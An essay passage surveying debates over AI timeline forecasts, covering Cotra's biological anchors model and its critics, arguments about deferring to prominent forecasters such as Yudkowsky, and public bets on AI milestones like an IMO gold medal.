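In the dialogue, a character called Humbali insists that anyone unsure of a short timeline should move towards 2050, because the wider distribution is more humble. Yudkowsky answers with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It is wider still, but it implies about 99 per cent confidence that AGI won't arrive within a thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. General doubt about one's own reasoning does not favour a later date any more than an earlier one.

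Yudkowsky declined to give a probability distribution of his own. He thought naming years harmed clear thinking, and admitted only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. A critic need not offer a rival forecast, and his argument about brains does not depend on one, but without it readers could not tell how far to change their own estimates. Alexander compared the position to a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it, and did not see how to update towards that.

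### Open Philanthropy's reply and the forum's

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative one. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) accepted most of the criticisms and defended a more modest use of the forecast. He argued that once a brute-force route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. The date when the brute-force route becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit, and a change of method before then would only make the real date earlier.

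This works only if the brute-force route would succeed. Yudkowsky had called that assumption tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky, replying to him that December, called a slightly weaker version tentative and probably true. This disagreement mattered more than the one about biology, because an upper limit on the resources a method needs is meaningless if the method doesn't work.

Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on power use, such as the brain's 20 watts, if AI performance had improved steadily with power and no better measure existed, but performance was improving steadily with computation. He also doubted that accepting the model meant accepting a date 30 years away. His own median was about 2060, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and come away with medians of 15 years or less. He did not mind the comparison with Moravec either, because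 if AGI arrives in the 2030s, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020, made in 1988 when nobody had a roadmap, will look rather good.

On LessWrong, the top-voted comment came from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both sides. He argued that forecasters should give hardware the most attention because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, gave figures from chess that support Shulman's argument: modern algorithms would have let someone win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, whereas modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But he added that the old algorithms basically could not reach the playing strength of 2015 on any amount of hardware, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about a steady halving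 time.

Alexander tested the model by changing Cotra's spreadsheet. He cut maximum spending from 1 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices, changed the weights and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change. But faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while lower spending and a slower fall in chip prices delay it. The changes therefore partly cancelled out, and his test could not show how much the median depended on algorithmic progress alone.

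In a 2022 red-teaming exercise, in which participants look for faults in an influential argument, a group on the EA Forum examined whether Karnofsky's published forecasts followed from his sources. He had given transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The group thought these figures followed reasonably from his sources, although the sources disagreed widely. Cotra's report gave 80 per cent by 2100, while another Open Philanthropy report, which used little information about AI itself, gave 18 per cent. The group asked Karnofsky to explain how he had weighted the sources, and noted that six of the nine pieces he linked came from his own organisation. Their check was weak for the years between 2036 and 2100, because they fitted curves only to the figures for those two years. The curve fitted to Cotra's figures gives 40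 per cent by 2060, although her own median was around 2050.

### The same model with other numbers

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her median moved ten years earlier, to about 2040. These were her personal views and no longer simply the model's output. She gave three main reasons for the change, none of which was Yudkowsky's objection to the method. Two correspond to inputs of the model. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which reduces the requirement, and she now thought that training with short horizons might be enough. The third was that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

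She had also put 10 per cent on 2026. A commenter pointed out that this left only five points for the four years to 2030, followed by more than three points a year until 2036, and suggested moving the 10 per cent to about 2028. Judgement can easily produce such a dip in yearly probability, which a growth model would smooth out.

Other people kept the structure of the model and replaced some of its parts.

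| Forecast | What changed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Original inputs | About 2050 |
| Alexander, 2022 | Less spending, slower price falls, faster algorithms, new weights | About 2065 |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | AI speeds up AI research | 2043 |
| John Crox, 2025 | Epoch's measured growth rates in Davidson's model | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, as he recalled in 2025 | His own value for each input | About 2030 |

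Yudkowsky took the 35-year range, from 2030 to 2065, to mean that people choose a date by intuition and then find inputs to match. But readers can also see exactly which inputs account for the difference, and some of those inputs can be measured.

### What the first six years showed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared the report's inputs with later events and concluded that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked. He wrote that AI had improved mainly because companies built bigger data centres, and that her projections of spending and chip prices had been fairly close. He also argued that the anchors mattered less than the dispute about them suggested, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would, in his view, hardly have changed the result.

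Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow benchmark, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. According to the figures Alexander takes from Crox, efficiency at the frontier tripled each year, while she had assumed it would grow by about 30 per cent. Using Hernandez and Brown's rate of about 1.7-fold a year would have closed only a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Alexander's explanation is that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and fast on hard ones.

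Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that becomes a more than 200-fold difference. He adds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In the medium-horizon example above, however, a faster rate alone does not change the date. If efficiency triples every year, the requirement reaches its 1,000-fold limit in 2026 and stays there until spending and hardware catch up in 2043. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward to 2032. So the assumed limit on improvement matters as much as its speed, at least in this simplified version.

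Alexander calls the original median about twenty years too late because the revised date of 2030 matches what informed people now expect. A weakness of this evidence is that it tests one forecast against other forecasts. Transformative AI has not arrived, and a forecast of a 50 per cent chance by about 2050 can't be proved wrong in 2026. Cotra's forecasts of growth in spending, hardware and efficiency can be checked for 2020 to 2025, and the efficiency forecast was clearly wrong.

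Her critics' records were also mixed. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the model mostly restated Moore's law. Alexander rejects that argument, but Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had used single values for quantities that needed distributions, which made the final curve too narrow.

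Alexander finds that no new paradigm has yet overturned the scaling trends, but he credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for short timelines, which is that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better. This argument omits the possibility that deep learning stalls and its replacement takes decades. Yudkowsky had reasons for thinking this unlikely, but they were claims about the pace of research, and he did not include them in his case against biological anchors.

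Yudkowsky (2025) judged the episode more harshly. His December post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claimed that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had held badly reasoned timelines, promoted them over saner ones and let them control funding. He invited readers to prove him wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled a confidential talk in 2018 whose hosts, people close to Open Philanthropy, wanted to take short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would draw others into building AI. If that is accurate, the public timelines were a poor guide to what some of Open Philanthropy's advisers believed. But this is one person's memory of a private event, and it does not show which beliefs directed the funding.

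Another commenter pointed out that many effective altruists had expected AI even later than Cotra did, that her report had mentioned advisers with shorter timelines, and that she had revised her dates within two years. Yudkowsky answered such defences by saying that "I don't know" would have been better than a lot of wrong claims. One participant objected that Yudkowsky had said more than this. His public remarks seemed to imply a median around 2028 to 2030, the participant argued, and would prove less accurate than Cotra's explicit forecast if AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky never published a distribution, so the comparison relies on other people's interpretations of his remarks.

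Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that he had built on Cotra's work. He had changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The AI Futures Project's model, as of August 2026, still sets a requirement in effective computation, but bases it on METR's time horizons rather than on biology.

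## Whether to defer to prominent forecasters

Few readers of the argument over biological anchors could check Cotra's inputs or Yudkowsky's account of AI research. They could instead move towards one forecaster's date because they trusted that person, which forum users call deference. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much.

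Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, posted his argument on the EA Forum in June, after Yudkowsky's April essay "Death with Dignity" treated human extinction from misaligned AI as virtually certain. He thought the essay caused a big reaction without offering substantial new arguments, which suggested that readers were responding to its author. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument on the subject a few months earlier. Garfinkel was concerned with the probability of catastrophe, but his clearest evidence was about dates.

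### Six examples

Garfinkel gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He also warned that he had not fully read some of the older texts and thought there was a 50 per cent chance he would have to correct something.

| What Yudkowsky claimed or did | Garfinkel's verdict | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| By 1999: nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | Clear miss | He was 20 at most, and later disowned his early work |
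| 2001: his own small team would build transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Clear miss | He had called it a guess |
| 2008: a few programmers with little computing power would build an AI that rapidly takes over | Overconfident, very likely wrong | A sudden jump is still possible |
| Early 2010s: the arguments gave about a 50 per cent chance of doom | Overconfident | The arguments were good, and many researchers now agree |
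| 2016: coherence theorems support the case for AI risk | Overconfident | Critics had refuted only a cruder version |
| Never publicly took this record into account | A reason to trust him less | He wrote at length about his early mistakes and still believes the rest |

According to coherence theorems in decision theory, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some utility function. Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher whose criticism Garfinkel had relied on, replied that he rejected only one argument from these theorems to AI risk, and that Yudkowsky might have had a better one in mind. Garfinkel later said he might drop the example.

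Only the first two examples are forecasts whose dates have passed. The next three are judgements about arguments, so a reader who finds those arguments convincing won't count them as mistakes.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed" and that he tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel therefore thought readers should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk. He still recommended reading the arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky had never asked anyone to defer to him.

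### The replies

Yudkowsky had not had time to check the post before it went up, and other people defended his position in the comments. One pointed out that deference would not serve his purposes. Yudkowsky had written that the field needed people who could have produced his list of dangers unprompted, and readers who merely agree with him don't meet that need.

Several people objected to the cherry-picking. One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to find every bad thing a widely admired woman had done. The list could even raise your opinion of her if you had expected a longer one. Suppose a determined search would find two clear misses in the writings of 95 per cent of overconfident forecasters with long careers, and of 80 per cent of well-calibrated ones. Someone who thought Yudkowsky equally likely to be either kind should then, after seeing two such misses, raise their probability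 that he is overconfident from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was sure he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

Garfinkel largely accepted this. In a follow-up, he said he had read old white papers and mailing lists some years earlier, formed a poor impression, and later picked the examples that came to mind first. He called his central claim "importantly under-supported" because he had not shown how to weigh the misses against Yudkowsky's early insights. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

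Yudkowsky's dates for AI look better or worse depending on which one a critic picks. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when an AI would improve itself to superhuman level. A commenter later counted this as a success, arguing that AGI in the 2020s had come to look likely and that almost nobody else in 1999 would have given it any real chance. But in 2001 Yudkowsky preferred 2008 or 2010. The commenter was also judging his 1999 forecast by a newer forecast, as Alexander did with Cotra's.

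Habryka thought it was unfair to use the nanotechnology prediction at all, because Yudkowsky had written much of that essay at about 17. He compared it to digging up somebody's school essays, and said he had once believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembled the one he was trying to assess. Somebody else added that disowning a prediction does not remove it from the record. Habryka replied that disowning it still matters, because a forecaster who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Yudkowsky had written some 20,000 words about his early errors, but Garfinkel thought they mostly explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about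 misaligned AI, and contained little about why his dates had been wrong.

Other replies listed successes that Garfinkel had mentioned only briefly. Yudkowsky had pressed people to take AI risk seriously when almost nobody else was talking about it, and a whole field had since moved towards his views. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since most people with clean records have never made a big claim. Garfinkel replied with an example in which somebody in 2020 gives a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their much lower estimates, though not to 50. The first person noticed something important, but the others may still have been better calibrated. Some of the credit for Yudkowsky's successes may also belong to other people. A commenter found a 1998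 mailing-list exchange in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained to Yudkowsky that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. This idea is now a standard premise of the case for AI risk.

The thread also shows how hard it is to grade an old prediction that lacks resolution criteria. The 2008 claim comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had put more emphasis on computing power and data. Four participants in the thread assessed the debate differently, though none disputed the history of deep learning. Garfinkel thought the rise of deep learning favoured Hanson. The writer Gwern Branwen thought it favoured Yudkowsky, because simple, general programs had replaced many specialised ones. Habryka cited Paul Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, saying he had meant Hanson's AI timelines,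 and that Hanson had done better on whether progress would be gradual and widely spread.

### Good ideas and good probabilities

Some commenters looked for evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement in other subjects. He had declared the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics obviously correct, and one critic cited this as further evidence of overconfidence. A former physicist replied that he agreed with Yudkowsky and trusted him more because of it. Christiano thought the claim couldn't be graded, since no new result had settled the question. Claims in another subject can show how confidently somebody tends to speak, but readers can't tell whether that confidence was justified until the questions are settled.

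Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but he treated this as a separate question from whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserved extra weight. Yudkowsky's defenders had tended to merge the two. Ngo thought innovativeness mattered more, because deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. He proposed correcting Yudkowsky's views for overconfidence and then giving them a large share of the weight. Suppose a project's value depends on a claim to which Yudkowsky gives 90 per cent and everyone else gives 10 per cent. Halving his figure to correct for overconfidence and giving it 30 per cent of the weight makes 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 per cent. The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would to everyone else, which Ngo considered a small difference given how uncertain such decisions are.

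Shah argued that the difference could be enormous. Work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If the probability of doom from AI is 50 per cent, the work matters in one future out of two. At 99.99 per cent, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, it matters in one out of 10,000, so it is worth 5,000 times less than at 50 per cent. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 per cent, and that the higher one applied only "without miracles". At 95 per cent, the work is worth 10 times less than at 50 per cent. People who wanted to defer to Yudkowsky were therefore unsure which figure to use, and the value of the work differed by a factor of 500 between the two.

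Ngo and Shah came closer to agreeing when Ngo suggested dividing resources among several people's recommended policies instead of averaging their probabilities. Shah called that reasonable, but pointed out that cutting one person's share from 50 per cent to 30 still redirects a fifth of the resources. Similarly, a funder can learn from Yudkowsky's reasons for his timelines without adopting his dates, but has to settle on some dates before paying for a fifteen-year research programme.

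Ngo also saw a problem with judging people by their public statements. Some forecasters state their inside view and others their all-things-considered view, and the second group will usually look more moderate and better calibrated. If readers reward this, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others, and those who did the original thinking lose influence.

### Who defers to whom

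Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, wrote that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, but he suspected that only a small fraction had formed an independent view. If so, everyone was treating everyone else's number as new evidence when all the numbers came from perhaps ten people. Clarke worried that this would make people overconfident.

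That October, Clarke and a colleague ran a survey, open to anyone who saw the announcement, asking whom respondents deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered, most often naming Cotra or their own inside view. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves, and suspected that having an inside view was "cool" and made people keener to respond. Metaculus got less weight than he had expected. The people named were more varied than he had expected, but some of the less popular choices probably deferred to the more popular ones, which would make the real variety smaller than it looked.

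The survey doesn't show how common deference is among forum users generally, because the respondents selected themselves. It had no question about how much weight they gave each person, and respondents had to decide how much checking turns a borrowed view into an independent one. One reader described this difficulty in a comment on the results. Even when they thought they had their own view, it owed a lot to knowing that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five or seven years. They said they would have given both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

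If ten people each report a median of 2035, but only two worked it out separately and the other eight copied it from one source, their agreement reflects only about three independent opinions, those of the two and that of the source. If the source then changes its date to 2045 and the eight follow, the group's average moves by eight years, although only one opinion has been reconsidered.

Copying also makes the average less accurate than it seems. If independent estimates have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 12 years, the average of ten such estimates would have an error of 12/√10, or about 4 years. In the group above, however, one opinion has eight tenths of the weight, so the error is 12 × √(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or almost 10 years. Counting each of the three opinions once would reduce the error to 12/√3, or about 7 years, but a reader can do that only if they know who copied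 whom.

Clarke therefore asked people to say whom they were deferring to when they gave a timeline. In one of the sample answers in his 2022 post, the person defers to Cotra because nobody else seems to have thought about the question as much. In another, the person spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model, gets a median of 2030, and admits to not knowing whether they accept all of its assumptions. That opinion is only partly independent, because it uses new inputs but keeps the structure of Cotra's model. If that structure is wrong, everyone who changed only the inputs has the same error.

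Some forecasters say how much deferring to others would change their forecasts. In the EA Forum discussion *Broad timelines*, one forecaster gave full automation of AI research and development about a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. The forecaster added that deferring to other experts would not lengthen these timelines by much, so readers can treat the figures as close to an inside view.

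### Who joins the field, and who gains from a short date

Forecasters who reached their views independently can still be a biased sample. A commenter on Garfinkel's post cited Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as a second very able researcher who had reached much the same conclusions as Yudkowsky. Another replied that nobody who disagreed with those conclusions was likely to become director of MIRI.

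The same thing can happen to a whole field, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it. If 250 of 1,000 equally well-informed people expect AGI before 2040, and half of those 250 join the field along with a tenth of the other 750, the field will have 200 members. Of these, 125 expect AGI before 2040, which is 63 per cent of the field compared with 25 per cent of the original group. This difference arises even though nobody has copied a date or reasoned badly. Garfinkel suspected a similar bias in estimates of AI risk, so he considered even the average view of people who had studied the subject a flawed guide. Asking AI researchers in general avoids some of this selection, but many of them have hardly thought about the question.

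People who changed their minds after joining the debate are less affected by this kind of selection. Garfinkel cited Karnofsky, who was publicly dismissive of AI risk at first, but later took it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. An early believer's agreement is weaker evidence, partly because overconfidence can lead someone to believe early.

Forecasters may also benefit from predicting an early date. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that predictions of near-term AGI bring in more funding, and that an organisation makes its claim impossible to refute by keeping its reasons secret. Her argument is a reason to discount a date given without reasoning by somebody who is raising money. It applies less to a forecast with published reasoning, which people can check whatever the author's motives. Incentives can also favour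 later dates or silence. The hosts of the 2018 talk, for example, reportedly feared that discussing short timelines would encourage others to build AI. Anyone who has publicly committed to a confident forecast, early or late, also has a reason to stick to it.

There is also an innocent reason why conversations in the field may sound more alarmed than the participants' forecasts. The forecaster in the *Broad timelines* discussion argued that work aimed at short timelines does more good, partly because fewer people are doing it now and it's easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Somebody who gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years might therefore spend most of their time preparing for that case, which means their choice of work is weak evidence of their median forecast.

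### The cost of ignoring people who know more

Some of Garfinkel's critics wanted forum users to stop grading people and discuss only arguments. One worried that nobody's arguments would be judged on their merits if readers first had to check the author's credibility. But most people can't assess every argument that matters to them. Garfinkel said that if he had ten hours to form a view on an application of nanotechnology, he would want to know what people who had already studied the question believed, and would not spend the time learning chemistry.

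Individuals usually forecast more accurately if they defer somewhat to experts. Suppose a newcomer's estimate has a standard error of 20 years, an expert's has a standard error of 10, and their errors are unrelated. Copying the expert halves the newcomer's error. The best weighted average gives the expert's estimate 80 per cent of the weight and reduces the error to about 9 years, only one year better than copying the expert.

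The newcomer gains only that one year by thinking independently, but a group loses much more when everybody copies one person, because they all share that person's errors. This is why Bensinger wanted nearly everyone in effective altruism to spend some time building their own models, even if the models turned out worse than an expert's. He thought people deferred to Yudkowsky far too much because they deferred too much in general. In his view, there should be much less deference overall, with a relatively large share of it going to Yudkowsky.

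## Public bets on AI progress

Garfinkel and his critics had trouble grading Yudkowsky's old predictions partly because nobody had written down beforehand what would count as success. People who bet have to do this, since they must first agree on an event, a deadline and odds. Two well-known public bets on AI from 2022 now have results, and in both the person who expected faster progress won. Both bets were about milestones far short of superintelligence, which is much harder to bet on.

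### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest of six problems for school students. The argument came out of a larger disagreement about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, with a lot of investment and economic growth before anything drastic happened, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and a sudden jump more likely.

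Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an event that would separate their views. Yudkowsky named things that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model, but neither would happen soon. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days", which left the Olympiad as the event to bet on.

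Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and the chance that one could solve the hardest problem at less than 4 per cent. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at more than 16 per cent.

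Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Under this scheme, an observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight without one.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad (IMO). A question about the bet on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, was titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Even this bet's terms had needed clarifying. The challenge it was based on required the AI to be open source, which Yudkowsky rejected as irrelevant to what AI could do. The two had also given the deadline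 at different times as "before the IMO" and "end of 2025", and would have disagreed about who won if an AI had first won gold between those dates. On the market's page, Christiano asked for the first wording because it was what he had been predicting when he gave 8 per cent.

### How much the medal should change anyone's mind

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He expected to update somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. One commenter thought a factor of 2 was far too strong an update for observers and suggested about 1.05, since neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by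 each man on a field in which Christiano had never worked.

Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was also low compared with other observers' estimates. One trader had bought the Manifold market down from 58 per cent to 40 and considered even that a bargain. Under the bet's scoring, a forecast of 40 per cent beats Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits, a larger margin than his over Christiano. Superforecasters, asked about the same result in 2022, gave a lower probability than Christiano did. The result is therefore a reason to trust Yudkowsky over Christiano on this question, but a weak reason to trust him over everybody else.

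Winning a gold medal is also a less direct test of general ability than it seems. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition explained that a program built for geometry could collect 14 of the 42 points. To win gold, it would then need to solve one easy combinatorics problem and one medium problem in algebra or number theory. The commenter thought a dedicated system might have scored 35 points on the 2015 exam without being close to solving the hardest problem.

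The medal is weakest as evidence on the original dispute, which was about whether progress would be gradual or sudden. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written before that year's contest, noted that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. That was a silver-medal performance, and Christiano had said in 2022 that silver would not surprise him. Going from silver to gold in a year is hardly a sudden jump. The result suggests that Christiano was wrong about how soon AI would win gold, but it is little evidence against his view that progress is gradual. After the market resolved, one LessWrong user admitted to having lost track of what the dispute was about.

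### Seven stand-ins for AGI

In April 2022 a LessWrong post urged the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm", giving a probability above 30 per cent that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and would win if no more than one of them happened by the deadline. People could take the bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at three to one in the pair's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

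Matthew Barnett later went through the list and was shocked at how poorly he had chosen:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A single training run using 10^30 FLOP or costing $1 billion | Training computation was doubling every six months, which was fast enough |
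| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes, unloads and stacks dishes reliably at near-human speed | Probably still a good choice |
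| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had misjudged what human-level driving looks like |

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. At those odds, Helm-Burger could expect to profit only if the probability of at least two milestones happening was above 75 per cent. The alarm had given a probability of only a little over 30 per cent for something more drastic. A commenter objected that somebody could therefore believe the alarm and still sensibly decline the bet.

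The odds are also a poor guide to what Barnett expected, since he thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He stood to win $1,500 or lose $500, so if he put the chance of losing at 60 per cent, his expected gain was still $300 (0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500). Readers who took the offer as a forecast of slow AI progress misread it.

Barnett became less confident within months. When a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH, he downloaded the problems, found many of them simple, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50 per cent. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9 per cent, which had made MATH look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid.

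Neither waited for the deadline, and Barnett did not think he had strictly lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, for instance, but the bet required more than 80 per cent on each of the 57 subjects. He conceded because he expected to lose and did not want to spend years hearing people declare victory early. Helm-Burger accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out better than expected. Later events support the concession. The Olympiad medal was one of the seven milestones, and three years later a commenter counted all the mathematics and benchmark milestones as met, though the robot and self-driving car milestones were not.

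One reader thought the concession should move Barnett to the dates given in the alarm, between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed because he had always seen a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. His median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with a mode around 2034. Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) explains part of the long tail. His forecast allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15 per cent chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong. Without those allowances, he would have weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039.

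If Barnett believed in that gap, though, the seven milestones were a poor test of his disagreement with people who had short timelines, because a sceptic could lose on all of them and still be mostly sceptical. He said he had chosen benchmarks because people with different views of takeoff could accept them as neutral, and they were neutral.

### Paying the pessimist first

Betting directly on superintelligence would avoid the need for proxy measures, but someone who expects it to kill everyone gains nothing from a bet that pays out afterwards. Even if people survive, money may matter much less. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay back a larger sum if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

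Suppose the sceptic pays X now, and the believer repays Y after t years if nothing has happened. The sceptic could instead have invested X at an annual return r and had X(1+r)^t. If p is the probability of the event, the sceptic's expected repayment is (1 − p)Y. The two are equal when

p = 1 − X(1+r)^t / Y

With X = $1,000, Y = $2,000, r = 5 per cent and t = 5, the invested money would grow to $1,276, and the break-even probability is about 36 per cent. In today's money, a sceptic who gives the event a 10 per cent chance expects to gain about $410, and a believer who gives it a 50 per cent chance expects to gain about $216.

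This assumes that both care only about the expected sum, that the sceptic can invest and the believer can borrow at the same 5 per cent, and that the believer will certainly pay if the world doesn't end. If the sceptic sees only a 90 per cent chance of being repaid in that case, the break-even probability falls to 29 per cent. A believer who can borrow $1,000 from a bank at 10 per cent will owe $1,611 after five years instead of $2,000. The bank loan is the better deal at any probability of doom, because the believer repays neither loan if the world ends.

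In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million per year. Assuming a 5 per cent annual return over 3.67 years, he calculated that he would break even if he received 60 per cent of the promised sum on average, which allows for a 40 per cent combined probability of extinction and default.

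Doubling the money in that time means paying about 21 per cent a year on top of inflation. Commenters told Colbourn to take out a loan instead. He answered that he had no stable income and could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at a rate of around 10 per cent that could rise. He bet mainly to show that he meant what he said, but he also thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. The bet is therefore evidence that Colbourn was worried, but it doesn't precisely measure his probability.

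Other people wanted to make the same bet if Colbourn could secure the debt. But a believer who locks away $2,000 as collateral to receive $1,000 has less to spend before the end than if they had never bet. A house avoids this problem because its owner can keep living in it. Colbourn was willing to offer his, but had heard secondhand that a lawyer thought the contract might not be enforceable.

Bets on AGI are even harder to word than bets on extinction. Kokotajlo once accepted $1,000 and promised to repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. The two sides listed requirements for AGI, but called the list a moving goalpost and left the decision to an arbiter. One user who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet asked for it to be cancelled if the major labs deliberately slowed down. Another user asked whether OpenAI had already met this condition by spending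 months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and the first user was not sure.

### Offers that nobody takes

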